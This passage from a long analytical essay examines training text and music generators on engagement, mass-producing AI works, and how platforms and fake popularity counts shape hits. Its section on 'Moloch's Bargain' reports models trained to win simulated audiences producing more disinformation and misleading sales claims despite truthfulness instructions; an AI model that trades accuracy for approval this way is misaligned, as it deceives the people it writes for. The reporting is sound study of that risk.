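where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new one favours outputs that the original would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of this drift. Without the penalty, training can end in nonsense that happens to score well, because a reward model trained on ordinary writing is unreliable on strange text.

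The best possible solution makes each output's probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the original model writes two titles equally often, and they score 0.6 and 0.5. If β is 0.05, the higher-scoring title becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If β is 0.5, it becomes only 1.2 times as likely. Even with the smaller β, a title that the original model writes once in a million attempts must score about 0.7 more than ordinary titles to become as common as all of them together. This kind of training therefore mostly increases how often a model produces outputs that it already produced sometimes.

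### Real clicks on Facebook

The best evidence from live use comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once.

Meta already had suitable training data because many advertisers had tested several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the picture, title and target audience unchanged. The researchers turned these tests into pairs of texts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They added a length penalty to the objective above because the model tended to write overly long ads.

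From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate curated ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

This was real behaviour by people who didn't know they were judging anything. But the study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how well either does against a human copywriter. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though they didn't create more ads. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so part of the gain may have come from the extra versions.

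Jiang and colleagues also trained the model only once, on old data, so it never learned from the results of its own ads. They expect repeated rounds of training would help it adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some. They trained it on clicks because purchases, which advertisers care about more, are too rare to give a clear signal.

With the new model, the ads drew more clicks from an audience of the same size, and Facebook didn't show them any more often. A hit, however, needs a much larger audience than usual.

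### Simulated networks and predicted shares

Researchers without their own platform have to build a substitute audience. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on a simulated social network. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1 on some topic, and a separate program rates each post from 0 (hostile) to 1 (favourable). Users who see a post engage with it if their opinion is within 0.2 of its rating, and their followers then see it too. The reward is √(F · A), where A is the number of users who engage and F is a readability score meant to keep the text fluent. The training objective also includes the drift penalty, with β set to 0.05.

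In one set of tests, the model had to complete the sentence "Cats are the most…". It learned quickly when users had positive opinions, since language models tend to write positive text anyway. When opinions were negative, it learned to write negative posts. In most networks, its posts reached nearly the largest audience possible from its position. Where opinion wasn't mostly positive, it clearly outperformed GPT-4o and other models not trained this way.

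Coppolillo and colleagues also ran simulations on real follower networks from X. They released AI-written posts and real tweets from the same starting users and found that the two got "highly comparable" engagement. Their pro-Brexit example fits this finding, with the AI's post reaching 2,799 users and the tweet 2,700, but on the anti-Brexit side the AI's post reached 2,422 users and the tweet 3,739. In a network discussing an Italian referendum, the AI's post and the tweet for "No" both reached 2,233 users.

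That exact tie is possible because only a post's sentiment and starting point affect how far it spreads. A witty post and a dull one with the same sentiment and starting point spread equally far, so the generator learned which attitude to express, which is much easier than learning to be interesting. The readability score is also a strange choice, because it rewards longer words and sentences, which make text harder to read. One of the AI's posts calls Brexit "the most gravity issue facing the UK". The simulation also has no randomness, so the same post from the same user always reaches the same people.

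Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Designed to Spread*, replaced the hand-written rule with a predictor trained on tweets about films and the 2024 Olympics. For a post c, it estimates pᵢⱼ(c), the chance that user j will share or answer the post after seeing it from user i. The post's influence score is

L(c) = maxᵢ (1/|U|) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(c),

where U is the target audience. This is the average chance of a response if the best-placed user posts it. The predictor treats any two users who responded to the same tweet as a case of spread, even if neither saw it through the other, so it may partly measure shared interests.

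A small network then learns how far to raise or lower features of a post, such as emotion, practical value and storytelling, and GPT-4 rewrites the text accordingly. If the influence score rises by ΔL, the reward is √(ΔL · C), where C measures how similar the new text is to the old one. C serves a similar purpose to the drift penalty, but it keeps the output close to the original message rather than to the original model.

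Rewriting raised predicted influence by 20.7% for text and 11.2% for images. GPT-4's rewrites, with no special training, raised it by 14.0% for text, so training accounted for only about a third of the text gain. The test used the 40 out of 200 posts with the lowest predicted influence, which had the most room to improve. A hundred people then compared originals with rewrites, and 62% of the time they said they would be more likely to share the rewrite. They never saw GPT-4's ordinary rewrites, so they may have preferred more polished writing.

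In August 2026, some of the same researchers published a successor, *From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which no longer fixes the editing features in advance. Their system represents posts as points in a mathematical space, starts from a real post, and moves towards points with higher predicted influence. A penalty keeps it near regions where real posts lie. A language model translates the final point into a description of a post's theme, structure, rhetoric and emotion, and GPT-4o rewrites an advertisement to match. The system repeats this from six or ten starting points and keeps the version with the highest predicted influence. For an audience of film fans, it turned an ad for retirement planning into a joke about films whose characters rush around without a plan.

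Predicted influence rose by 16.5% among film fans and 40.7% among people interested in SpaceX. The method from *Designed to Spread* raised it by 4.5% and 12.0% on the same ads. In a separate test, 50 people who follow films on X preferred the new system's posts to the older system's 64% of the time.

The search for better points contributed little, since the predicted gains were still 16.1% and 37.9% without it. Choosing among several versions mattered more. One ordinary rewrite by GPT-4o raised predicted influence among film fans by 0.6%, while the best of six raised it by 8.0%. For the SpaceX audience, one rewrite raised it by 2.7% and the best of ten by 23.8%. Picking the highest of several predicted scores raises the average predicted score even if the differences are only prediction errors. The human comparison is therefore better evidence, although the participants only said what they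 would share. As Lei and colleagues increased the number of versions to as many as 100, the predicted gain levelled off and the ads generally moved further from their original message.

### Winning approval by stretching the truth

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what else changes when a model learns to win an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people choosing between them. The model then learned to imitate the version most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the reasons they gave.

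The trained models won between 50% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. The best result was for Qwen's social media posts, where the "7.5% engagement boost" reported in the abstract means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time. In a human test, people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had chosen them 55.9% of the time, so they were a good substitute for real people on this task.

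The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation also rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under the second method, even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the source said at least 78. A sales pitch from one of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

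But the same method reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, but that is only about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, though the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore fairly good that training on approval leads to exaggeration, but mixed on whether it leads to outright falsehood.

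The false details probably arise because the reward counts only wins, and a simulated customer can't check what a watch case is made of. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims. But on a feed that counts angry corrections as engagement, that backlash could count as success.

### Computer-bred music that stopped improving

These experiments were mostly too short to show how far optimization can go. DarwinTunes, an older project with real listeners, ran much longer. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) started with a population of 100 short computer-generated loops of sound. Visitors to a website rated loops in batches of 20, from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The software paired the ten best loops in each batch and mixed their code, with random mutations, to make 20 new loops that replaced the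 batch. 6,931 people took part over 2,513 generations.

The noise turned into something like electronic dance music. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that listeners later compared loops from different generations. Their ratings showed that average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity stopped increasing at about the same time.

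One might guess that the loops had become as pleasing as such loops can be. The researchers estimated which combination of chords and rhythm would please listeners most, however, and found that the loops hadn't reached it. They then used the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in appeal. The first term is the gain from choosing good parents, and the second is what the offspring gain or lose relative to their parents. If the chosen parents are 0.3 points better than the average loop but their offspring are 0.3 points worse than the parents, the next generation is no better than the last. MacCallum and colleagues attributed most of the plateau to offspring being less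 appealing than their parents.

These losses have two likely causes. Mixing two loops may separate a rhythm from the chords that suited it, or good music may be so delicate that random mutations usually spoil it. Chris Adami, whose commentary the BEACON Center summarized, thought the first explanation was probably right. The DarwinTunes researchers said they wanted to test both ideas by changing the mutation and mixing rates.

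*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012) objects to the assumption in DarwinTunes that changes are rare and random. Human musicians often alter what they copy, and they do so in particular directions. In earlier experiments by Kirby and colleagues, people learned and passed on artificial languages, which came to resemble real ones without anyone selecting the best versions. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review, takes this as a reason to study the makers of music as well as its audience.

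The objection matters for today's generators, which have learned from human work and don't splice songs together at random. They can keep a rhythm with the chords that suit it, so they may avoid the problem that stopped DarwinTunes from improving. Their improvement could still level off for other reasons, such as the drift penalty, errors in the reward model, or the limit on how well anyone can predict success.

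DarwinTunes also left out the social side of music. An article in The Conversation suggested adding a form of social selection, such as "repetition by acclaim". The project showed that ratings can turn noise into music that people quite like, but its loops never had to compete for popularity.

### From a higher average to a hit

The newer systems have the same limitation. Their tests used different measures of success, but none let people see what was already popular and respond to it.

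| System | What counted as success | Could one person's choice affect another's? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | Real clicks per showing | Perhaps, through which version Meta showed next |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Users reached in a simulated network | Yes, by passing posts on, but users ignored popularity |
| Qian and colleagues | Predicted responses, and the stated preferences of 100 people | No, people judged alone |
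| Lei and colleagues | Predicted responses, and the stated preferences of 50 people | No, people judged alone |
| El and Zou | Choices by simulated people, and stated preferences of real ones | No, each judged alone |

Even without social influence, beating one rival is much easier than beating many. Suppose people's valuations follow a bell curve, and a rewritten post beats an ordinary one 62% of the time, as in the *Designed to Spread* test. If one person compared the rewritten post with 47 ordinary ones, it would come first about 5% of the time, compared with about 2% for an ordinary post.

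A higher average produces some extra hits. In a market with a tail exponent of about 2, such as film, raising every work's audience by 6.7% makes each work about 14% more likely to pass any given high threshold. A company that used to have ten hits in 10,000 releases would have about eleven.

Social feedback could make the gain larger. In the trial-offer model, if people are always 6.7% more likely to try a work than an equally good rival, the work eventually gets 14% more downloads than the rival at a feedback strength of 0.5, and 91% more at 0.9. But few works get enough time to build such a lead, and the gain is tiny if appeal only gives a work a head start in downloads, as in the Music Lab version of the model. Raising a head start of four downloads by 6.7% adds about a quarter of a download.

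The rewards may also steer generators away from hits. Meta's pairs record which text won but not by how much, so a text that doubled the click rate counts the same as one that barely won. The square root in the reward used by Coppolillo and colleagues would favour safe posts when reach depends partly on luck. Suppose one kind of post always reaches 400 people, and another has a 1% chance of reaching 100,000 and otherwise reaches nobody. The second reaches more people on average (1,000), but if both are equally readable, the safe post earns a reward proportional to √400 = 20, while the risky one earns 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3, on average. Training would therefore teach the generator to write the safe post. This could also make its output more uniform, as visible popularity did in the drawing experiment.

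A company could instead reward a generator for each work's total audience, but that audience depends partly on luck. Training on the Music Lab world where "This Upcoming Winter" did best would have reinforced whatever features the song had, while training on the world where it did worst would have discouraged them.

With enough data, the luck averages out, but the data needed is very different for clicks and for hits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, a company needs roughly 120,000 showings of each version of an ad. To detect a 6.7% rise in the average audience of its songs, it would need about 87,000 songs from each version of the generator, assuming the standard deviation of those audiences is five times their mean. It would have to release all of those songs and wait to see how each one did.

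## Making many works instead of picking the right one

A company that released 87,000 songs to test a generator might find a hit by chance, without having learned how to make one. Hardly anyone could afford to look for hits this way when every song needed musicians and a studio. Cheap generation allows a producer who can't predict which work will succeed to release a great many.

If each work has probability p of becoming a hit, and works succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n works becomes a hit is

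P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

Suppose each song has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit. A producer who releases 90,000 songs has a 59% chance of getting at least one hit, and one who releases 300,000 has a 95% chance, even if neither can predict which song it will be.

Since P depends almost entirely on the product np, making more songs has the same effect as making each song more likely to succeed. A generator whose works draw 6.7% larger audiences would have about 14% more hits in a market like film. For the producer with 90,000 songs, a 14% improvement in p raises the chance of a hit from 59% to 64%, but so does releasing 102,600 songs without improving p. If a hit earns $50,000 and the other songs earn nothing, the average song earns 50 cents, so releasing more songs is profitable only if each costs less than that to make and release.

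The formula also relies heavily on the songs succeeding or failing independently. Suppose the 90,000 songs are really 90 ideas with 1,000 variations each, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. Each song still has a 1-in-100,000 chance, but the chance of having any hit falls from 59% to 0.09%. Real catalogues are somewhere in between. Training that pushes a generator towards one safe style could therefore improve each song's odds and still make the producer less likely to have a hit.

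### Surprises among the weaker prospects

The music industry went through a milder version of this change after 2000, when digital technology made recording and distribution much cheaper. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) note that the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 and ask what listeners gained from the extra music.

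In their argument, a record label releases a song if it expects the song to earn more than it costs. If the cost falls from $1,000 to $100, the label also releases songs that it expects to earn between $100 and $1,000. With perfect forecasts, every one of these extra songs would earn less than the songs the label was already releasing. But forecasts are poor, so a few of the extra songs earn far more than $1,000.

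Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the size of this effect using American sales of digital songs in 2011. They predicted the success of each new song from facts such as the artist's earlier sales, genre and record label. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in the songs' appeal to buyers, as inferred from sales.

They then imagined that only a third of the year's new songs had come out. Listeners would have lost benefits worth about $10.1 million if labels had kept the songs with the best forecasts, but only $0.5 million if labels had somehow kept the actual best sellers. The extra releases were therefore worth nearly 20 times as much as they would have been in a predictable market, because they included some of the year's best-liked songs.

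Better forecasts quickly reduce this advantage. When Aguiar and Waldfogel gave their model extra information that raised its R² from 0.32 to 0.43, the ratio fell from nearly 20 to 7.6. Making many works partly substitutes for predicting hits, so a company that can't predict them has more reason to make many works.

The gain was small in absolute terms, since Americans spent about $7 billion on recorded music that year and could still choose from over two million older songs. The factor of 20 may also be too high, because the estimates are based on sales and so overstate the appeal of songs that sold well through luck. If a song sold well mainly because of early luck, another would probably have taken its place, so listeners would have lost little without it. But its label would still have had an unexpected hit, which is all that a producer of many works needs.

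### When everyone makes many works

The 59% figure depends on each song's chance staying at 1 in 100,000 however many songs come out. That chance can't stay constant if listeners have only so much time.

Suppose exactly one song becomes a hit each day, all songs have the same chance, and ordinary musicians release 100,000 songs a day. A producer who adds 90,000 songs has a 47% chance of having the day's hit (90,000 out of 190,000). The chance is lower than 59% because the producer's songs compete with one another as well as with everyone else's. It falls much further when others copy the strategy.

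| Producers releasing 90,000 songs each | Total songs per day | Each producer's chance of having the hit | A musician's chance with one song |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | – | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 190,000 | 47% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 9% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 9.1 million | 1% | 1 in 9.1 million |

A hundred producers would together release nine million songs a day, but there would still be only one hit. No producer could do better by going back to a single song, because that would reduce the chance of having the hit from 1% to almost nothing.

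Costs limit how many producers can do this. If a hit earns $50,000 and each song costs 10 cents, a producer making 90,000 songs a day spends $9,000. With four such producers, each earns about $9,800 a day on average and makes a small profit. A fifth would reduce the average to about $8,200, and all five would lose money. If the cost falls to one cent per song, 54 producers can operate without losing money. Entry works the same way in Catovic's model.

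Total attention can grow, as when Instagram's users spent more time on their phones in 2026, but people can't listen to ten times as much music just because there are ten times as many songs. Trial listens may run out before total attention does. If a song needs 100 listeners before anyone can tell whether it is catching on, 90,000 songs a day need nine million trial listens, and a better generator doesn't make those listens easier to get.

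Listeners may still benefit, because the best of a million songs should be better than the best of 100,000. But if quality follows a bell curve, it will be only about half a standard deviation better, and someone has to find it among the million.

In some markets, making many works seems to have achieved very little. AI-generated works have flooded CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games and animation, but *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that hardly anyone buys them. Someone who needs a model of a particular chair won't buy a different object just because it is popular, so lucky hits are less likely in a marketplace like this than in a video feed.

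### Half of the uploads, a few percent of the streams

Aguiar and Waldfogel's comparison involved about 90,000 extra songs for all of 2011. The French streaming service Deezer now receives nearly that many fully AI-generated tracks every day, according to an October company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, AI-generated tracks make up more than half of the tracks it receives.

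AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play their own tracks and collect royalties. If 85% of these streams were fake all year, real people playing AI tracks would account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

AI tracks' small share of streams on Deezer is a poor measure of their appeal. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and leaves them out of its editorial playlists, so most listeners will come across one only if they search for it or follow a link. Total streams also include older music, which lowers the share that any new music can get. Suppose new releases get 20% of all streams. If AI tracks were half of the new releases and as popular as the rest, they would get only 10% of all streams.

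Nor is every upload an attempt at a hit. Deezer believes that most people who upload these tracks intend fraud, and a fraudster may prefer thousands of tracks with a few plays each to one track that attracts notice. (Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has some interest in describing the problem as serious.)

A hit rate of 1 in 100,000 is probably too high. Deezer detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. At that rate, about 420 of them would have been hits. The true number is probably far smaller, since journalists still treat an AI-made song in a major chart as news. If the rate is one in a million, 90,000 tracks have about a 9% chance of including a hit, even before rivals respond.

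AI content is much more common in feeds that don't filter it out. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the video-software company Kapwing examined 10,742 videos that TikTok showed to new accounts and classed 59% of them as AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. This isn't a clean measure of appeal either, because a new account has no history on which to base recommendations. Still, the share of AI content in what people see seems to depend heavily on the platform, ranging from almost none to most of it.

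When people avoid AI music, it is rarely because they can hear the difference. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one real one in a blind test, and 97% couldn't tell which was which. If they had to label each song separately, random guessers would have failed only 87.5% of the time, so many of them must have been confidently wrong. With only three songs, the result depends a lot on which ones the test used. It also shows only that AI songs can pass for human ones, not that they can be hits, since most unsuccessful human songs would pass too.

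Many listeners already have some AI music without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In that year's survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The gap is large, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

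The 57% could be true even if AI tracks are a tiny part of what people save, because small chances add up over many tracks, as they do over 90,000 attempts. If each newcomer has 500 tracks, and each track has a 1-in-600 chance of being AI-generated, then about 57% of newcomers will have at least one. The figure does show that some AI tracks get past the first hurdle and reach ordinary listeners, at least on the services the newcomers had left.

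### AI-made songs in the charts

A few AI-made songs have done much better. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2026. He and his producer denied that the song was AI-generated. The hip-hop producer Medasin then showed how easily he could reproduce its vocal style with Treblo, a music generator.

In August, Treblo released a tool that detects songs made with its software. According to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), the tool labelled "Rubberz" as "very likely Treblo", and the company says the tool's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. Treblo's co-founder said someone had apparently used the model "to find a sound that millions of people connected with".

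Fenix Flexin was already well known as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, so "Rubberz" had better odds than an anonymous upload. He also shared snippets before releasing the full song, so people could react to it early. The song is good evidence that AI-made music can hold a large audience, but weak evidence that an unknown producer could do the same by uploading enough tracks.

The best example of an outsider's success comes from South Korea. Pyo (2026), in *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond*, describes "Forest of the Heart", a song by a YouTube creator called Joseon HipHop, who wrote the lyrics and used the music generator Suno for the melody and vocals. It reached number 89 on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's most closely watched music chart.

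A second song, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", did far better. This rock ballad by the project Meomuru came out on June 23, 2026. By mid-October it was number 3 on Melon, after many people had used it as background music in short videos (Lee, 2026, *AI-assisted song climbs Korean charts as copyright rules struggle to keep pace*). It reached number 1 on November 13 and stayed there for more than a week. At the end of November, it beat new releases by the K-pop groups TXT and ILLIT on the television music show *Inkigayo*. About 98% of its points on the show came from digital music (Pyo, 2026, *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*), and it got none in several other categories.

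Meomuru had no existing fans and no television promotion, so fame can't explain the song's success. The song took nearly five months to reach the top, which is slow if its success came entirely from a lucky first day. It did especially well with listeners in their thirties and forties, perhaps because its lyrics are about the gap between childhood dreams and adult life. But each video that used the song exposed more people to it, so either quality or cumulative advantage could have produced the slow climb.

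*AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) identifies the people behind Meomuru as Glorywave, a duo who have written songs for Korean singers for a decade. They developed the concept and wrote the lyrics, and Suno produced the melody, arrangement and vocals. The duo then refined the melody and chords and corrected the AI singer's Korean pronunciation. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that the producers stress the importance of human curation.

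A songwriter can also curate many attempts, generating a hundred versions of a chorus in an afternoon and keeping the best one, without asking the public to listen to the other 99. This avoids the shortage of trial listeners, but it depends on the songwriter's judgement. Melon also requires some human involvement. It rejects tracks made only from prompts when it reviews new releases, so its chart is a poor place to look for hits from fully automated mass production.

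These three songs show that people can make hits with AI, but so far there is no sign that a system trained on engagement made any of them. The makers used general music generators, and reports on the songs describe human choices about lyrics, sound and release rather than any training on plays or likes. Such training is possible, since APEX collected streams and likes for AI-made songs, and a generator's owner would have more data.

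### Fifty videos a week

The Chinese makers of AI videos whom Tang and colleagues studied come closer to optimizing for engagement, although they do it by hand. They treat each video as a disposable experiment and choose what to make next based on how earlier ones performed. The ADM+S Centre says the researchers call them "operators" rather than creators because their main skill is knowing how platforms work and building a production system around that knowledge.

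A maker who produces 50 videos a week makes about 2,600 a year. If each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a hit, the chance of having even one in a year would be under 3%. Yet some makers reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that would be about 12 to 32 dollars per video. They can evidently make a living from moderate successes, such as clips with 100,000 views, and don't have to wait for an enormous one. (Those who earned nothing have probably quit, so these incomes may not be typical of everyone who tries.)

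Unlike the producer in the opening calculation, the makers also learn from experience. Suppose one format in 20 is promising, meaning that one in 50 of its videos passes 100,000 views, compared with one in 1,000 for other formats. A maker who picks formats at random will have about one such video every ten weeks, while one who has found the promising format and sticks to it will have about one a week. These makers test ideas before mass production, which can help them find promising formats. They also find many of their formats by copying. A format's advantage lasts only until viewers tire of it or too many rivals copy it.

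They also run several accounts on several platforms. This may help with early luck, because each account gives a format a partly separate start. Someone with eight accounts whose audiences don't overlap much has something like the eight worlds of Music Lab, and can then concentrate on whichever account takes off.

404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes a similar approach on Instagram, where many accounts post AI videos several times a day. In computer security, "brute force" means guessing a password by trying every combination. Here the videos are the guesses, and the recommender tests each one for free by showing it to some users and measuring their reaction. One clip, in which a strange creature turns into a spider and then a sort of giraffe in a shopping mall, got 362 million views. It was clearly a hit, but nobody knows how many similar clips failed.

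The largest experiment in mass production is probably China's market for micro-dramas, which are soap operas that people watch on their phones in very short episodes. *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* (Qian, 2026) reports that the country's broadcasting regulator counted about 430,000 new ones in the first eight months of 2026, over 90% of them AI productions. This was thirteen times the previous year's number. Even if people had spent twice as much time watching micro-dramas, the average audience per drama would have fallen to less than a sixth of what it was.

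A few dramas can draw huge audiences when the average is low. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, reports that the eight-episode drama *ENEMY* passed 800 million views, even though about 128,000 short dramas came out in the first quarter of 2026.

Landymore (2026) reports in *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* that the regulator had removed nearly 500,000 micro-dramas by early December 2026, about 280,000 of them for being formulaic. The regulator also called on platforms to show low-quality ones less often in trending lists, search results and recommendations.

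## Controlling popularity counts and rankings

Platforms can do what the Chinese regulator asked because they decide what goes into trending lists, search results and recommendations. This control may also let them make hits without predicting them. If early popularity decides which of several good songs becomes a hit, a platform can choose the hit by controlling which song is popular early on.

Pólya's urn shows how far this could go. If two equally good songs start with a and b downloads, the first song's final share has an average of a/(a + b) and a variance of

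ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

When "Harbour" and "Lanterns" start with one download each, nobody can predict the winner. If the app's owner instead displays 90 downloads for "Lanterns" and 10 for "Harbour", "Lanterns" ends up with 90% of downloads on average, with a standard deviation of only three percentage points. The owner can now forecast this market almost perfectly without having become any better at judging songs.

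The urn assumes that the feedback strength r is 1, but several experiments point to weaker feedback. Suppose r is 0.5 and both songs have 10 real downloads, but the app shows 100 for "Lanterns". Each count then grows at a rate proportional to its square root, so, ignoring chance, √L − √H stays constant. By the time "Harbour" reaches 10,000 downloads, the app shows about 11,400 for "Lanterns". The ten-to-one lead has shrunk to 14%, but the 90 fake downloads have still put "Lanterns" about 1,300 real downloads ahead.

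False signals of popularity are much older than the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions claques, who applauded or heckled in theatres for money, and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with fake bids. Most of the fake streams on Deezer are instead meant to collect royalties.

### The best and worst songs change places

Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up to the first Music Lab experiments. The study had 12,207 participants. They let a normal ranking form, then reversed the download counts in two worlds so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. A third world kept its true counts. After the reversal, the site counted new downloads accurately, so the false ranking could either fade or become accurate.

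Songs that had only looked popular generally became popular, and songs that had only looked unpopular generally stayed less popular. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

This seems to conflict with van de Rijt's finding that the false lead shrank in every pair where the worse song had received it. But a lead can shrink throughout an experiment and still be there at the end. The trial-offer model also suggests why the best songs recovered first. If r is 1, the better song is k times as good, and the worse one has m times as many downloads, they draw level once the worse song's count has grown by a factor of

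m^(1/(k−1)).

Suppose the best song is three times as good as the worst, and the swap gives the worst a ten-to-one lead. The best song catches up when the worst song's count reaches 3.2 times its starting value. In the middle of the ranking, the better song of a pair might be only 5% better, with a false deficit of 1.2 to one. Although this deficit is much smaller, the better song doesn't catch up until the leader's count reaches 38 times its starting value.

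False popularity would therefore do little for a bad song competing with a very good one, but it could do much more for one of many songs of similar quality. Content generators can produce such songs in large numbers.

The swap also made popularity match quality less closely. Participants downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the counts sent them to songs they didn't like. In the original Music Lab experiments, the typical participant listened to only one song, so people who chose badly at first often didn't try another. Fewer downloads hurt a platform that misleads its users, but not an outsider who inflates the popularity of one song.

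### One vote, one donation

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller manipulation on a real social news site, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly chose some of more than 100,000 new comments to receive a single extra vote. An extra up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. An extra down-vote had no significant effect on the final score, because other users corrected it.

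The up-vote had a lasting effect on ratings, but those ratings came from people who were already looking at the comment, so the result doesn't show that one vote can bring a work a much larger audience. The effect also depended on the topic, so an up-vote might do nothing for some kinds of content.

Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) ran a similar test on four sites. They gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success, such as a donation on Kickstarter, a signature on a petition, a good rating for a product review, or an award for editing Wikipedia. Recipients did better afterwards on all four sites. On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects that received a donation from the researchers later attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the rest.

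Larger gifts added little. The comparison between one and four donations, which implied an r of about 0.47, comes from this study. Receiving any donation at all seems to matter most, perhaps because a project with no backers looks like others have already rejected it.

These field tests suggest that false counts can easily help many works a little but are a poor way to turn any one of them into a hit. The tests changed only what people could see about a work's past success, but a platform can also change whether people see the work at all.

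### What goes at the top of the page

Suppose the app lists its two songs in order of downloads, "Lanterns" happens to be ahead, and visitors are twice as likely to try the song at the top. Nobody pays attention to the counts, so r is zero. As before, 60% of the people who try "Harbour" like it enough to download it, and 50% of those who try "Lanterns" do.

Of every 300 visitors, 200 try "Lanterns" and 100 of them download it. The other 100 try "Harbour" and 60 download it. "Lanterns" therefore keeps the top position, unless chance overturns its lead early on. Sorting by popularity can thus lock in the worse song even when nobody chooses a song because it is popular. The theorem that early luck doesn't matter when r is below 1 doesn't apply here, because it requires that the site never change the order of the works.

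A site could order works in other ways. A quality ranking starts with the works that people are most likely to download after trying them. A random ranking shuffles the works anew for each visitor. A performance ranking uses quality and current popularity to find the order that should produce the most downloads from the next visitor.

The table compares these rankings in a market where r is 1. "Lanterns" starts with ten downloads and "Harbour" with one. The top position is again twice as visible, and the calculation ignores chance.

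| Ranking | Song at the top | Downloads each when "Harbour" draws level | Long-run share of "Harbour" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | "Harbour" | about 50 | 100% |
| Performance | "Harbour" | about 50 | 100% |
| Random | each half of the time | about 13,000 | 91% |
| Popularity | "Lanterns" | never | 0% |

Every row has the same songs, listeners and unlucky start. With a quality ranking, "Harbour" is the better song and also has the better position, so its downloads grow 2.4% whenever those of "Lanterns" grow 1%. With a popularity ranking, downloads of "Harbour" grow only 0.6% for the same 1%.

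Random ranking gives 91%, even though r is 1 and "Harbour" is better, because random order helps whichever song is behind. A turn at the top nearly doubles the chance that someone tries a song that is far behind, but it does almost nothing for a song that nearly everyone tries anyway. Random order therefore helps "Harbour" catch up at the start and later keeps people trying "Lanterns".

Quality and performance rankings agree when there are only two songs, but they can differ when there are more. The best order for the next visitor sorts songs by

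aᵢ(qᵢ − λ),

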